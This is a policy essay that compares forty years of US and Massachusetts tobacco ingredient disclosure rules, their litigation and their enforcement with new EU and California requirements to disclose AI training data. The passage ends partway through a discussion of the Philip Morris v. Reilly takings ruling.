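# What mandatory tobacco ingredient disclosure teaches about disclosing AI training inputs

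## Tobacco additives, AI training inputs and the purposes of disclosure

Since the 1980s, tobacco companies have been legally required to tell governments, and sometimes the public, which substances they put into cigarettes. The European Union has had a similar rule for AI since August 2025, requiring companies that offer general-purpose models, which can handle a wide range of tasks, to publish a summary of their training material. California has its own training data law. Because the tobacco rules have some forty years of filings, lawsuits and bans behind them and the AI rules have almost none, tobacco is a reasonable place to learn what such duties achieve and how they fail.

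### What additives do in a cigarette

An additive is a substance that a manufacturer adds to the tobacco, the paper or the filter. SCENIHR's *Addictiveness and Attractiveness of Tobacco Additives* (2010), an opinion from a scientific committee that advises the European Commission, includes everything added during manufacture except water. The tobacco leaf does not count, though most of the danger comes from burning it. *Website Use and Effects of Online Information About Tobacco Additives*, the report of a Dutch trial, puts the number of additives available to manufacturers at 673 and the number in the average cigarette at 68. A handful make up most of the weight. Philip Morris International's figures for cigarettes sold in Germany, which SCENIHR reproduced, gave maximum levels of about 29 milligrams of sucrose, 27 milligrams of propylene glycol and 0.07 milligrams of vanillin in a cigarette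 with 700 milligrams of tobacco.

The most familiar use of additives is to add flavour. Winnall (2019), in *Additives that increase the attractiveness of tobacco products*, a chapter of an Australian reference work, describes how factories spray the leaf early in processing with a "casing", a sauce of sugars, cocoa, liquorice and fruit extracts, and near the end with a "top dressing" of aromatic oils in alcohol. Smokers can recognise some of the resulting flavours at once, such as cherry or menthol. Regulators call a noticeable taste or smell other than tobacco a characterising flavour, and additive bans usually target these. Other flavourings are less noticeable. Leaf varies with the weather and the soil, so companies use additives to make one batch taste like the last.

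Glycerol and propylene glycol keep tobacco moist, because dry tobacco gives a harsh smoke. Sodium and potassium citrate help keep a cigarette lit, as Winnall explains in *Additives that modify the processing, shelf-life and burn rates of tobacco products* (2019). Makers treat the paper to control how fast it burns, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's diagram *How a Cigarette Is Engineered*, and smokers inhale smoke from everything that burns, including the paper.

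The additives that matter most for public health are probably those that make smoke smoother. Nicotine is rough on the throat. Menthol numbs the mouth and throat, liquorice sweetens the smoke, and added sugars soften it by making it more acidic. Winnall links smoother smoke to young people taking up smoking and to smokers finding it harder to quit. SCENIHR identified no additive that is addictive by itself, but thought menthol may indirectly make nicotine more addictive by letting smokers inhale more deeply. Authorities differ on ammonia compounds. The FDA's *Chemicals in Every Cigarette* states that they can make cigarettes more addictive by changing how easily the body absorbs nicotine. SCENIHR accepted that they free up more nicotine in the smoke but was uncertain whether smokers absorb more of it. Even with a complete and honest list of ingredients, a regulator would therefore still need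 laboratory work to determine their effects.

Cigarette smoke would still kill without additives. Cigarettes contain more than 7,000 chemicals, called constituents whether or not anyone added them, and FDA's *Chemicals in Tobacco Products and Your Health* traces many of them to the plant and to burning. The growing tobacco absorbs cadmium and lead from soil and fertiliser. Curing, the drying of the leaf, produces a class of carcinogens called tobacco-specific nitrosamines. Lighting the cigarette creates more chemicals, including carbon monoxide and benzene. FDA's *Chemicals in Every Puff of Cigarette Smoke* reports more than 70 chemicals linked to cancer. Additives contribute some constituents, since burnt sugar yields formaldehyde, but the smoke of "natural" brands without additives still carries all the carcinogens of the tobacco itself.

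Some smokers mistakenly blame additives more than tobacco for the harm of smoking. *Smokers’ unprompted comments on cigarette additives* reports that participants in seven focus groups blamed additives for part of the harm, and one woman said, "I don't think it's the tobacco that's killin' me". A list of additives may do her more harm than good if it leads her to switch to an additive-free brand.

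### How developers build a model

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them.

Developers first gather data, using automated crawlers to copy text from the public web. They add books, computer code, archives licensed from publishers, and synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Software then filters out duplicates, spam and garbled pages, and tries to remove some personal or abusive material. *Training Data Transparency in AI*, a 2023 memo from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, mentions research on the biases that common quality and toxicity filters introduce.

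Pre-training is the long and expensive stage. The software cuts the text into short pieces and has the model predict each piece from the ones before it. It then compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right piece more likely. Over trillions of pieces, the model picks up grammar, facts, programming and the habits of the people who wrote the text. The weights are not an archive of the data, and as Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, a model can absorb a document without ever reproducing it. This makes it extremely hard to check a developer's account of its data by questioning the finished model.

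A pre-trained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller and more selective data, turns it into a product. People write sample requests with good answers, and the model trains on those. Raters then compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a second model that predicts what raters will prefer, and adjusts the main model to score well with it. Many developers now also use automatic grading on problems with checkable answers, and feedback from other AI models that apply written rules. Much of what users notice comes from this stage, including the tone, the flattery and the refusal of dangerous requests. Shen and colleagues cite reporting on Kenyan workers who did some of this work, annotating traumatic material without job security.

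The term "training inputs" covers the training data and the data and procedures used in fine-tuning. A disclosure rule limited to web pages and books omits fine-tuning, the stage at which developers most deliberately shape what the model does.

### The ingredient label as an argument

Two groups with different aims have compared AI training data to the ingredients listed on a packet. Machine-learning researchers did so first, proposing "dataset nutrition labels", standard descriptions that would help people who build models avoid incomplete or biased data. Shen and colleagues credit academic advocacy of this sort with helping to bring about the European and Californian requirements.

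Lawyers have since adopted the ingredient-label comparison for use in court. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, call California's law "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label". They work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that filed a brief defending the law against a suit by the AI company xAI. They argue that the law's burden is ordinary because developers need only describe their datasets in general terms, without handing over source code, weights or trade secrets, and because courts have long let governments require basic facts about products that affect millions of people. They add that food manufacturers also fought nutrition labels for decades.

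The comparison overstates what the law requires. A food label names each ingredient, while a description in general terms is closer to "contains grains and sweeteners". Food labels have also worked less well than their reputation suggests, and Shen and colleagues present their history as a warning. In random samples in 1994, the FDA found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and both American agencies in charge of food labels later stopped random sampling. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained two court injunctions over misleading labels. Shen and colleagues find similar problems in AI data policy, with gaps between goals and required disclosures, between requirements and enforcement, and between disclosure and any change in conduct.

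Tobacco is a closer match for AI than breakfast cereal is in how companies justify secrecy. Cigarette makers have given their fullest ingredient lists to governments but kept them off the packet, arguing that recipes are trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because rivals lack it and that its owner takes steps to protect. According to Hugging Face, the more secretive AI developers may likewise regard the make-up of their training data as a competitive advantage, or may fear lawsuits over uses of doubtful legality.

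### Who receives the information

A government can collect reports in confidence. Since 2003, the Netherlands has required tobacco producers and importers to report all their additives to the government, with amounts, functions and known health effects. Confidentiality greatly weakens the trade-secret objection, so a regulator can ask for exact figures. However, outsiders cannot tell whether those figures are accurate or whether the regulator has read them.

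The public may instead get only a summary. In Germany, the authorities received the amount of each tobacco ingredient, while the public website that SCENIHR examined in 2010 gave amounts only for major ingredients and named 22 of the 50 most used. Several companies published their own lists, but these gave only the highest amount of each ingredient in any of the company's brands, so readers could not tell which brands contained it. Summaries of AI training data are limited by scale as well as by any reluctance to disclose. The usual format is a datasheet, a short document on a dataset's origin, contents and processing, which can convey only limited information about a collection of millions or trillions of items.

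Full disclosure would mean publishing the exact recipe of each cigarette brand or, for a model, the training data itself. The nonprofit EleutherAI put its text collection, The Pile, online for anyone to study. Google released the code for rebuilding C4, its set of filtered web text, and the LAION image collection provided captions and the web addresses of the pictures. Developers can also give partial access, such as a search tool that lets people check whether a given text is in the data without releasing the rest. Shen and colleagues treat this as a separate level of access because some purposes need it. For example, a novelist cannot learn from a summary whether a developer used her book. When Shen and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no policy required developers to offer such a search.

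Without a requirement to disclose, large companies have moved towards saying less about their training data. Google built a reproducible dataset, C4, in 2019, but published only one sentence about the data behind its PaLM 2 model in 2023.

### How disclosure might change a product

Disclosing what goes into a cigarette or an AI model changes the product only if someone acts on the information. That could be buyers, regulators, outsiders who sue or campaign, or the maker.

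Disclosure could lead buyers to choose differently, but only if they see the information, understand it, and have something better to switch to. Shen and colleagues cite the legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who argue that most people find mandated disclosures neither comprehensible nor useful. The smokers who blame additives show that people can also draw the wrong lesson. Business customers may make better use of the information. Whitmer and Rashkovich mention companies that use AI hiring tools, which have already drawn litigation. These companies cannot assess their own legal risk without knowing something about the data behind the tools.

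Regulators can act on confidential reports as well as public ones if the law gives them the power to do so. According to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026), an advocacy group, the guidelines to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty urge governments to make companies disclose ingredients to the authorities, and to prohibit or restrict ingredients that make tobacco more palatable. Australia has banned all flavours, sugars and menthol in tobacco products since July 2025, after years in which companies filed ingredient reports with its health department, though this does not prove that the reports led to the ban.

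Outsiders need developers to publish what their models were trained on, in as much detail as possible. Researchers found child sexual abuse images in a dataset behind one of the first popular image generators, and Whitmer and Rashkovich stress that the public knows this only because those researchers could inspect the dataset. But openness also invites lawsuits, which can lead companies to disclose less. After a copyright suit brought up Meta's use of Books3, a collection of books, to train its first Llama model, the company cut its public account of Llama 2's data to one paragraph and a page of safety and bias analysis. Shen and colleagues think a developer may rationally prefer a penalty for inadequate disclosure to the copyright or privacy claims that fuller disclosure could bring.

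Finally, the maker may change the recipe before anyone complains, because it does not want to be seen using a particular ingredient. This requires a disclosure that ties the ingredient to a named product, since a list that pools a whole industry's additives does not embarrass any one company. Reformulation is also the hardest effect to detect, because if a company drops a substance before the first filing date, the reports never show that it was used. Nor does reformulation necessarily make the product safer, since a cigarette maker can replace a notorious additive with an obscure one.

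These routes make conflicting demands on a disclosure rule. Publishing companies' reports lets buyers and litigants use them but gives the companies a reason to be vague, whereas secrecy may make the companies more candid. Judging how a tobacco or AI scheme has fared therefore means asking what companies had to report and to whom, whether courts and agencies accepted their claims of secrecy, whether anyone used the reports, and whether the products changed as a result. The last question is the hardest to answer because recipes and training methods also change for reasons unrelated to disclosure, such as cost, fashion or a rival's success.

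## United States federal reporting: pooled lists from 1984, brand-level reports from 2009

In 1981 the US Public Health Service could not assess the dangers of cigarette additives because manufacturers had not told it which ones they used. In 1984 Congress required them to report their additives, but the terms protected the companies so much that the reports were of little use. In 2009 Congress passed a second law, which required manufacturers to report the ingredients of each brand and their amounts.

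### One list for a whole industry

The 1984 rule, now the U.S. Code's *List of cigarette ingredients*, requires every company that makes, packages or imports cigarettes to send the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) a yearly list of the ingredients added to the tobacco. The list does not identify the company or the brand, and it need not include quantities or anything added to the paper or the filter. Companies may appoint someone to file for them, and the big cigarette makers all used one law firm, Covington & Burling, so HHS received a pooled list of their additives. If AI developers filed on these terms, a regulator would get a list of every website that any of them had crawled, without learning which developer had crawled which site.

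Congress also requires the department to treat the lists as trade secrets, appoint a custodian to store them "in a locked cabinet or file", and record the name of everyone who inspects them. A committee of Congress can demand a list, but the Secretary must then notify whoever filed it.

The first lists were due on 2 April 1986, under HHS's *Notice Regarding Requirement for Submission of List of Ingredients Added to Tobacco* (1985). Also in 1986, Congress extended the scheme to snuff and chewing tobacco, and required those companies to report the nicotine in each product as well. HHS gave the work to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CDC asks for a chemical name and a registry number for each additive, because "sugar" could mean fructose, glucose or sucrose. It does not accept lists by email because it does not trust email to stay confidential, and it keeps the lists in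 a locked safe inside a locked office.

When the names and numbers are in order, CDC issues a certificate of compliance. Without one, a company cannot sell cigarettes in any state or bring them through customs, so companies have a strong reason to file. The certificate does not affect which additives they use. CDC also cannot check whether companies report honestly, because it knows of no laboratory test that would recover the complete ingredient list from a finished cigarette.

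HHS made little use of what it received. The law allowed it to research additives and to warn Congress about any that the Secretary thought dangerous, but set no timetable and gave it no power to restrict them. CDC's *List of Ingredients Added to Tobacco in the Manufacture of Cigarette Products* (2014), a request for permission to continue the scheme, lists three reports to Congress, in February 1990, July 1990 and March 1993, and says that CDC sends such reports only when Congress asks for them. It puts the government's annual cost at $140,000, including $20,000 for laboratory research and $3,000 for 3% of one supervisor's time. That budget could support a filing system but hardly a research programme. The 77 companies that filed spent about $23,000 between them.

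Even a well-funded office would have struggled to use these lists. Torruella (2002), in *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court opinion on a Massachusetts disclosure law, pointed out that the federal government did not know which additives each brand contained, so it could not warn consumers about harmful additives in specific brands or study how additives in the same cigarette interact.

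The scheme is still running, at least on paper. In June 2026 CDC announced in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official gazette, that it wanted to keep collecting the smokeless tobacco lists. It expected 11 companies to spend 1,713 hours each, compared with 6.5 hours for a cigarette company, presumably because of the nicotine measurements. An earlier request for public comments received none. In the notice, CDC tells companies to mail their reports to its Office on Smoking and Health, but the government laid off that office's staff in April 2025. In July 2026 the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the office as shuttered.

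### The 1994 release

The companies ended the secrecy themselves on 13 April 1994, the day before their executives were to face a congressional hearing, by publishing a list of what they put in cigarettes. The Roanoke Times' *Cigarette Additives Disclosed* (1994) put the number at nearly 600 and attributed the release to pressure from Congress. The exact figure was 599, according to the Reuters report in The Independent, *Tobacco firms publish cherished secrets*.

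The published list gave no quantities, brands or combinations. R.J. Reynolds, the company that distributed it, stressed that nearly all the additives also occur in food. Ron Davis, chief medical officer of Michigan's health department, answered that a substance safe to eat may not be safe to burn and inhale. He gave the example of cocoa, which made cigarette tar more carcinogenic, according to the Surgeon General's 1984 report.

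The confidential filings were also useful to the companies. In a statement that the Winston-Salem Chronicle (1994) printed in May, Philip Morris complained of an "unauthorized release" of some ingredients, denied that any were hazardous, and said that it submitted its ingredients to HHS every year. Few readers would have known that the submissions did not show what any given brand contained.

The companies had guarded the list as a trade secret for years, but there is little sign that publishing it hurt them competitively. It named 599 ingredients without amounts, which is not enough information to copy a cigarette. Torruella noted in 2002 that the ingredients used across the industry were public, but rivals still could not obtain the complete ingredients of any one brand. The case for secrecy was therefore much weaker for the pooled list than for the recipes, though the 1984 law protected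 the list as if it were a recipe.

The most important revelation about additives in those years came from the Wall Street Journal, where Alix Freedman reported in October 1995 that companies were using ammonia compounds to strengthen the effect of nicotine. The Pulitzer Prizes' *The Wall Street Journal, by Alix M. Freedman* (1996) honours that work. She drew on internal reports from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, which called the contents trade secrets and denied that ammonia increased the nicotine a smoker absorbs. A list of ingredient names could not have started that dispute, because it would not have shown what the ammonia was for.

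### Brands with "no additives"

Reading that cigarettes contained 599 additives probably made some smokers want cigarettes without any. In August 1997, R.J. Reynolds began advertising its Winston brand as additive-free. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *August Tobacco Smoke Alarm Sounds on…* quotes the slogans, including "Winston Just Got Naked, No Additives, No Bull", and condemns them for implying that the cigarettes were healthier.

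The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, agreed with the critics, and in March 1999 it charged that Reynolds had no reasonable basis for suggesting that Winston was less hazardous than other cigarettes. Reynolds settled and agreed to print this sentence in its advertisements: "No additives in our tobacco does NOT mean a safer cigarette." For the first year, the sentence had to appear in nearly all Winston advertisements, even those that did not mention additives. Commissioner Orson Swindle explained that he was convinced many consumers understood "no additives" as a health claim, and that he expected the belief to linger for a year without a correction.

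The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (1999) describes an order that would normally last 20 years and required the disclaimer to appear in a box at least 40% of the size of the Surgeon General's warning. Reynolds also had to tell the FTC about changes to Winston's formula that might affect the order. This requirement covered only one brand, and the FTC obtained it only because of a misleading advertisement.

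The FTC imposed the same disclaimer on Natural American Spirit, a brand that had always been marketed as pure (FTC, *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order*, 2000). The disclaimer did little to deter smokers. Donahue (2015), in *Natural reaction* in the trade magazine Tobacco Reporter, described sales that "skyrocketed" while the American cigarette market shrank. By then the brand was among the ten best-selling in the country, despite its higher price.

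In August 2015 FDA's *Santa Fe Natural Tobacco Company, Inc* (2015), a warning letter to the brand's maker, treated "additive free" as a claim of reduced risk, which companies need the agency's permission to make. The maker agreed in January 2017 to drop "additive-free" and "natural" from its labels and advertising, but kept "Natural" in the brand name. Truth Initiative's *Natural tobacco agreement fails to protect the public from misleading claims* criticised that concession. The non-menthol packs now carry the line "Tobacco Ingredients: Tobacco & Water". The company told retailers that the cigarettes had not changed, CSP Daily News reported.

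Winston is the best early example of a product that changed after a disclosure, though the evidence that disclosure caused the change is thin. Reynolds removed the additives three years after the list came out in 1994, but a general taste for natural goods would explain the change equally well. American Spirit went on sale before the first federal lists were due, so the 1994 release cannot explain its recipe. Leaving out additives did not make either brand's smoke safer. The companies had found that they could sell additive-free cigarettes to smokers who overrated the danger of additives, and American Spirit grew despite fifteen years of printed disclaimers.

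### Section 904 and its brand-level reports

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of June 2009 gave FDA authority to regulate tobacco products. It banned fruit and other characterising flavours in cigarettes, but not menthol, and imposed a far wider reporting duty than the old one.

*Section 904 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* gave companies six months from the 2009 Act to list everything they add to the tobacco, paper, filter or any other part of a product, with the quantity in each brand and sub-brand (Kool Blue is a sub-brand of Kool). Companies must also describe the nicotine in each product and hand over every document written since the 2009 Act on the health effects of their products. FDA can also demand their research on those effects and their marketing studies. Companies must give FDA 90 days' notice before they use a new additive or increase the amount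 of an existing one, and must report removing or reducing an additive within 60 days of the change.

A second set of reports covers constituents. The Act required FDA to list the harmful and potentially harmful ones by June 2011. Companies would then report the amount of each in every sub-brand, and by June 2012 FDA would start publishing the figures each year "in a format that is understandable and not misleading to a lay person".

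The duty to publish covers constituents, such as the amount of benzene a cigarette gives off, but not ingredients, such as the amount of liquorice added. A separate section of the Act keeps reported trade secrets confidential but lets FDA staff use them. Congress thus avoided the dispute over recipes that Massachusetts lost in court when it tried to publish ingredients by brand.

The pooled lists continued after brand-level reporting began. In 2013 the White House budget office told CDC and FDA to find out why the government needed both. The agencies replied that the two collections were similar but not duplicates. States and customs officers relied on CDC's certificates, FDA had no authority to issue them, and Congress would have to rewrite three statutes to merge the two systems. CDC also proposed using its lists to check the accuracy of FDA's data each year. But the lists need not name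 brands or amounts, so they would be a poor check on brand-level data, and the certificates probably better explain why the lists survived.

### The figures that FDA did not publish

FDA issued its list of 93 harmful and potentially harmful constituents in 2012, some months late. It accepted that companies might be unable to test for all of them. *Reporting Harmful and Potentially Harmful Constituents in Tobacco Products and Tobacco Smoke* (2012) selected 20 for which laboratories already had established methods. Eighteen of the 20 apply to cigarette smoke, including carbon monoxide, formaldehyde and benzene, while makers of smokeless tobacco report nine. In the document, which is still a draft, FDA called this a temporary use of its enforcement discretion.

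FDA missed the June 2012 deadline for publication. On a page from that period, *Harmful and Potentially Harmful Constituents (HPHCs)*, it promised to publish amounts for specific products, in a consumer-friendly format, by April 2013. It missed that date too. In August 2013 it held a joint meeting of its advisory committees on tobacco science and risk communication. The committees agreed that FDA had no adequate way to present the figures and should wait until it had studied how people would understand them and act on what they believed.

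The committees had a worrying precedent in federal reporting on tar and nicotine. In 1966, the Public Health Service concluded that smoke with less of both would probably do less harm (National Cancer Institute, 2020). From 1967, the FTC sent Congress annual smoking-machine measurements for each type of cigarette. The report on cigarettes sold in 1993 covered 1,107 varieties, 14 of them with a milligram of tar or less and 12 with 25 milligrams or more. The industry's laboratory did much of the testing while the FTC monitored it.

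Smokers will naturally read such a table as a ranking of danger. But people do not smoke the way the testing machines do. Many who switched to a cigarette with a lower reading smoked more of them or inhaled more deeply, which could cancel the benefit. Companies used the official numbers to market "light" cigarettes. Freedman quoted a Merit advertisement, "You can switch down to lower tar and still get satisfying taste", from decades of advertising that cited the government's rankings. A federal court found in 2006 that the companies had known for decades that low-tar cigarettes offered no clear health benefit, and had known that worried smokers would treat them as a reason not to quit.

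The FTC came to doubt its published figures, which were accurate machine readings but had misled people for thirty years. In 1998 it asked HHS to review the whole test. The FTC (1999) cited studies linking changes in smoking behaviour and cigarette design to an increase in a type of cancer that occurs deeper in the lung.

Constituent figures could mislead in the same way. If FDA published the amount of acrolein, a toxic gas, in the smoke of every brand, a smoker might reasonably switch to the brand with the least. The new brand might contain more of something else, and her overall risk might not change, but she might feel less need to quit. To understand the figure, she would have to know what a microgram is, how much acrolein her lungs absorb, how much is dangerous, and what the other 92 chemicals on the list do. The cigarette maker Altria conceded that the available tests do not reflect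 the range of ways people smoke.

American law supports a strict reading of "not misleading". In one Florida case, a court held that a label describing a drink as a cranberry and pomegranate flavoured juice blend was probably misleading because little of the juice came from either fruit, though every word on the label was true. Some uses of the figures would still meet this standard. For example, they could help show smokers how much less of some chemicals they would take in from a different type of product, such as a low-nitrosamine smokeless tobacco, where the difference in risk is probably large.

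From 2015, FDA and the National Cancer Institute paid for research on how to present the data. Researchers at the University of North Carolina, which won one of the grants, first commissioned a legal review of what "understandable", "misleading" and "lay person" mean, then used it to help design surveys of how the public interprets messages about constituents. The lawyers concluded that a person who can merely repeat a number has not understood it. For a product as dangerous as tobacco, understanding might have to include some effect on behavior.

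This research began three years after the publication deadline, reversing the order in the Act. Section 904 told FDA to carry out periodic consumer research on the list it had published and to advise Congress, within five years of the Act, whether to continue or modify publication. Congress evidently expected FDA to publish first and make corrections later. The light-cigarette episode is a good argument against that approach, since the government took decades to correct the tar ratings. But FDA could have limited the damage in other ways, such as by publishing ranges for whole classes of product. Instead, outside scientists lost access to the brand data because of a worry about how smokers would read it.

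FDA had published no brand-level figures by 2017, and it appears to have published none since. FDA's *Harmful and Potentially Harmful Constituents* (2021), an entry in the government's data catalogue, describes a planned agency website that would first explain the health effects of the chemicals and later let users search by brand and sub-brand. The catalogue lists the entry as last updated in July 2025, but the entry still describes the search as a plan, and its data date from February 2015.

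In April 2026 the FDA added 18 chemicals to its official list of constituents that harm or may harm health, bringing the total to 111 (FDA 2026). It had proposed them in August 2019. The additions include propylene glycol and glycerol, two of the most common additives. The agency presented the list of names itself as a gain in transparency and did not mention amounts by brand.

### What FDA can do with the recipes

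FDA does use composition data when it reviews new products. The law counts any cigarette as new if its maker has modified it since 15 February 2007, even by changing an additive. The maker then needs FDA's permission to sell it. It can compare the cigarette with an older product to show that the two are "substantially equivalent". If it has only added, removed or adjusted an additive and the change is minor, it can ask for an exemption from that comparison. Products with no older equivalent, such as most e-cigarettes, need a full application showing that their sale would protect public health.

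According to FDA's *Tobacco Regulation Activities*, a report to Congress for the year to September 2025, the agency refused 652 exemption requests for cigarettes that year and granted 45. The report does not give reasons. An exemption is the easiest route for a proposed recipe change, and a refused company can try another. The pooled lists could never have led to hundreds of refusals in a year, but FDA's power to refuse comes from the rules on new products, and the agency would have it even if section 904 did not exist.

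The slower route had a large backlog. FDA decided three equivalence reports for cigarettes that year and had 481 pending at the end of it. Another 2,296 were pending for cigars. For e-cigarettes, 145,566 full applications were pending, even after the agency had rejected 187,071 and authorised five. FDA told Congress that it had halved its backlog of full applications, but most of that reduction came from rejections.

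Money was not the main constraint. The tobacco industry funds FDA's Center for Tobacco Products through fees of up to $712 million a year, and the centre spent or committed $664 million in the year to September 2025. It carried $374 million forward, more than usual because HHS had ordered savings. E-cigarette companies pay no fees, although their products account for much of the centre's work.

Hiring has been harder. The Examination, a global health news organisation, reported that before the 2025 cuts HHS had asked for 400 more staff for the centre and had special powers to recruit quickly. People hired under those powers generally started on probation, which left them exposed to the firings that began in early 2025. In 2022 the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that Congress created to support FDA, reviewed the centre and raised concerns about its transparency and backlog. Tobacco Reporter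 published a rebuttal this March by Matthew Holman, who argued that the centre had improved notably over the past year. Holman was once its chief scientist but now works for Philip Morris International, which needs the centre's approvals.

In the spring of 2025 the government sent layoff notices to 229 of the centre's employees and forced out its director, Brian King. A group of states sued, and a court halted the mass layoffs. By February 2026 the agency had withdrawn all the notices except for eight people who had already moved to other jobs in the centre. The centre had 1,090 employees in September 2025, and 97 of them, nearly all in management or enforcement, were on paid leave awaiting dismissal. The Office of Science, whose staff assess what is in a product, had 586 employees and was mostly unaffected.

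The layoffs did more damage to the centre's ability to write rules. They eliminated the expert team that drafted and revised its regulations, according to an article from the Food and Drug Law Institute. The Office of Regulations had 24 people in September 2025, and by September 2026 both it and the centre had permanent directors again. To collect figures on all 111 constituents, FDA would have to go beyond its draft, which has covered 20 since 2012.

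## Massachusetts: ingredient lists blocked in court, nicotine reports kept

In 1996, Massachusetts passed a law that required brand-level reports on tobacco, thirteen years before Congress did, and allowed the state to publish them. The tobacco companies sued that year and eventually won on ingredient disclosure. They never challenged the requirement to report how much nicotine their products deliver, and those reports have given researchers more than a decade of figures on how cigarettes changed.

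### The Disclosure Act

The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 307B*, known as the Disclosure Act, requires every manufacturer of cigarettes, snuff or chewing tobacco sold in the state to send the Department of Public Health an annual report on each brand. The report must list everything the maker added except water, tobacco and sheet made wholly from tobacco, in descending order by weight, but it need not give amounts. The list would have looked to smokers much like the one on a food packet, but it would have brought rivals much closer to the recipe.

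The department could publish an ingredient only if it had "a reasonable scientific basis" for concluding that publication "could reduce risks to public health". It then had to ask the state's attorney general whether publication would be an unconstitutional taking, meaning a seizure or destruction of private property without compensation, and could publish only if the attorney general said it would not.

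The department's regulations also required it to give a company 60 days' notice before publishing anything, and the company could prevent publication by withdrawing the product from Massachusetts or reformulating it. A later amendment let the company suspend the process by filing a lawsuit. Until all these steps were complete, the department had to keep the lists confidential.

Because companies could reformulate, the law could have changed products as well as labels. If the department announced that it would name a harmful additive in a popular brand, the maker could remove the additive to avoid the embarrassment. Torruella, who wrote the lead opinion in the case that ended the scheme, cited a law review article by Robert Hur in a footnote about companies facing Canadian disclosure rules. Some had left those markets, and others had changed the brands sold there to avoid disclosing certain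 ingredients. The footnote is some of the most direct evidence that disclosure can change a recipe, but it is second-hand and does not show that the new recipes were safer.

Massachusetts wanted the lists for research as well as for smokers. It hoped to study the combinations of additives in real brands, especially brands popular with young people. It also suspected that some additives increased nicotine delivery in cigarettes advertised as low in nicotine.

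The companies' case rested on how carefully they guarded their formulas. Only a few people at each company knew the full formula of any brand, and suppliers signed confidentiality agreements and shipped ingredients in packages that disguised the contents. Several companies had tried and failed to copy a competitor's cigarette by chemical analysis, which identified the chemicals in the product but not the recipe. The companies argued that a ranked list of ingredients would supply much of the missing information. Massachusetts did not dispute this, and by the final hearing it also accepted that the complete lists were trade secrets. It therefore had to defend the law by arguing that a state may sometimes reveal a trade secret.

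Philip Morris also fought ingredient disclosure rules outside the courts. The study *Hiding in the Shadows* describes how the company used third parties to oppose them.

### From preemption to the Constitution

The companies first argued that federal law preempted the Act, leaving no room for a state rule on the subject. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, rejected this in August 1997. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris v. Harshbarger* (1997), a summary of the ruling, the judges reasoned that the Act did not regulate advertising or require companies to give information directly to the public. They also found no sign that Congress had meant to keep tobacco ingredients secret nationwide or to stop states from collecting information about them. The secrecy rules for the pooled federal list therefore applied only to the federal government.

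The companies did better on their constitutional claims. In December 1997 a trial judge suspended the ingredient reporting requirement, and the First Circuit upheld that order in 1998. In September 2000 the trial judge made the order permanent, ruling that the Act took property without compensation, denied the companies due process and interfered with interstate commerce. Massachusetts could no longer require companies to submit brand-level ingredient information, even in confidence.

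A divided panel of three appeals judges reversed him. The First Circuit then withdrew the panel's opinion and reheard the case en banc (as a full court), though only three judges sat. In December 2002 they ruled two to one for the companies, and each judge wrote a separate opinion.

### What the Supreme Court had said about pesticide data

The Supreme Court had dealt with an alleged taking of trade secrets only once, in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), and all three judges in Massachusetts relied on that case. The chemical company Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides. It objected when the agency proposed to disclose the data or use them to assess rivals' products. The Court held that trade secrets are property if state law treats them as property. It then asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected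 when it submitted the data, which depended on the version of the pesticide law in force at the time.

From 1947 to 1972 the law did not promise secrecy or specifically authorize the government to disclose the data. The Court held that without such a promise Monsanto could not reasonably expect its data to stay secret, so disclosing it was not a taking of Monsanto's property.

The 1972 version expressly prohibited the EPA from disclosing trade secrets. Monsanto could rely on that promise for data it submitted between then and 1978, when the law changed. Disclosing those data would be a taking that the government would have to pay for.

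From 1978, pesticide law let any qualified person request health, safety and environmental data, even if the company called them a trade secret. Rivals could also rely on the data if they compensated the company that first submitted them. The Court found no taking of the data Monsanto submitted under these terms, because the company knew the terms and got a valuable registration in return. The law still normally kept manufacturing processes confidential, along with certain details of deliberately added inert ingredients, which are a pesticide's closest equivalent to a cigarette's flavouring recipe.

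Massachusetts relied on the 1978 version, arguing that the companies now knew the state might publish their lists, so by continuing to sell there they would accept the terms, as Monsanto had.

### Torruella's three-part test

Torruella rejected that comparison. Monsanto had already handed over its data and objected to what happened next, while the tobacco companies sued before handing over anything. He thought the promise of secrecy in the 1972 law did not decide the case either, because Massachusetts had promised no lasting secrecy. He therefore used the general test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978) for whether a regulation goes so far that it is a taking. The test has three parts: the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, the regulation's economic impact, and the character of the government's action.

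Torruella concluded that the companies had at least some reasonable expectation of secrecy. He reasoned that a state cannot cancel a property right merely by passing a law that ignores it. Massachusetts had protected trade secrets since at least 1868. The hardest precedent for the companies was *Corn Products v. Eddy* (1919), in which the Supreme Court held that a seller has no constitutional right to sell goods without giving the buyer "fair information" about them. That case concerned a Kansas labelling law, but the syrup maker already printed its ingredients on the label, so the Court had hardly faced the question of a secret formula. Torruella also thought that fair information could be less than a full list. Federal food law, for example, lets makers group some additives as "spices, flavoring, and coloring".

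He covered the economic impact in only a few lines. The companies had spent millions of dollars on their formulas, publication would make the formulas much easier to copy, and brands such as Marlboro were worth billions. He called the possible loss tremendous.

He thought these two parts alone might not amount to a taking, and decided the case on the character of the state's action. Regulation may make property worthless without taking it. The Supreme Court had let the government ban the sale of objects containing eagle parts, even lawfully acquired ones, which left their owners with almost no way to earn money from them, but the owners kept the objects. Once a state publishes a secret formula, the secret no longer exists, and the company cannot sue a rival for using information that is already public.

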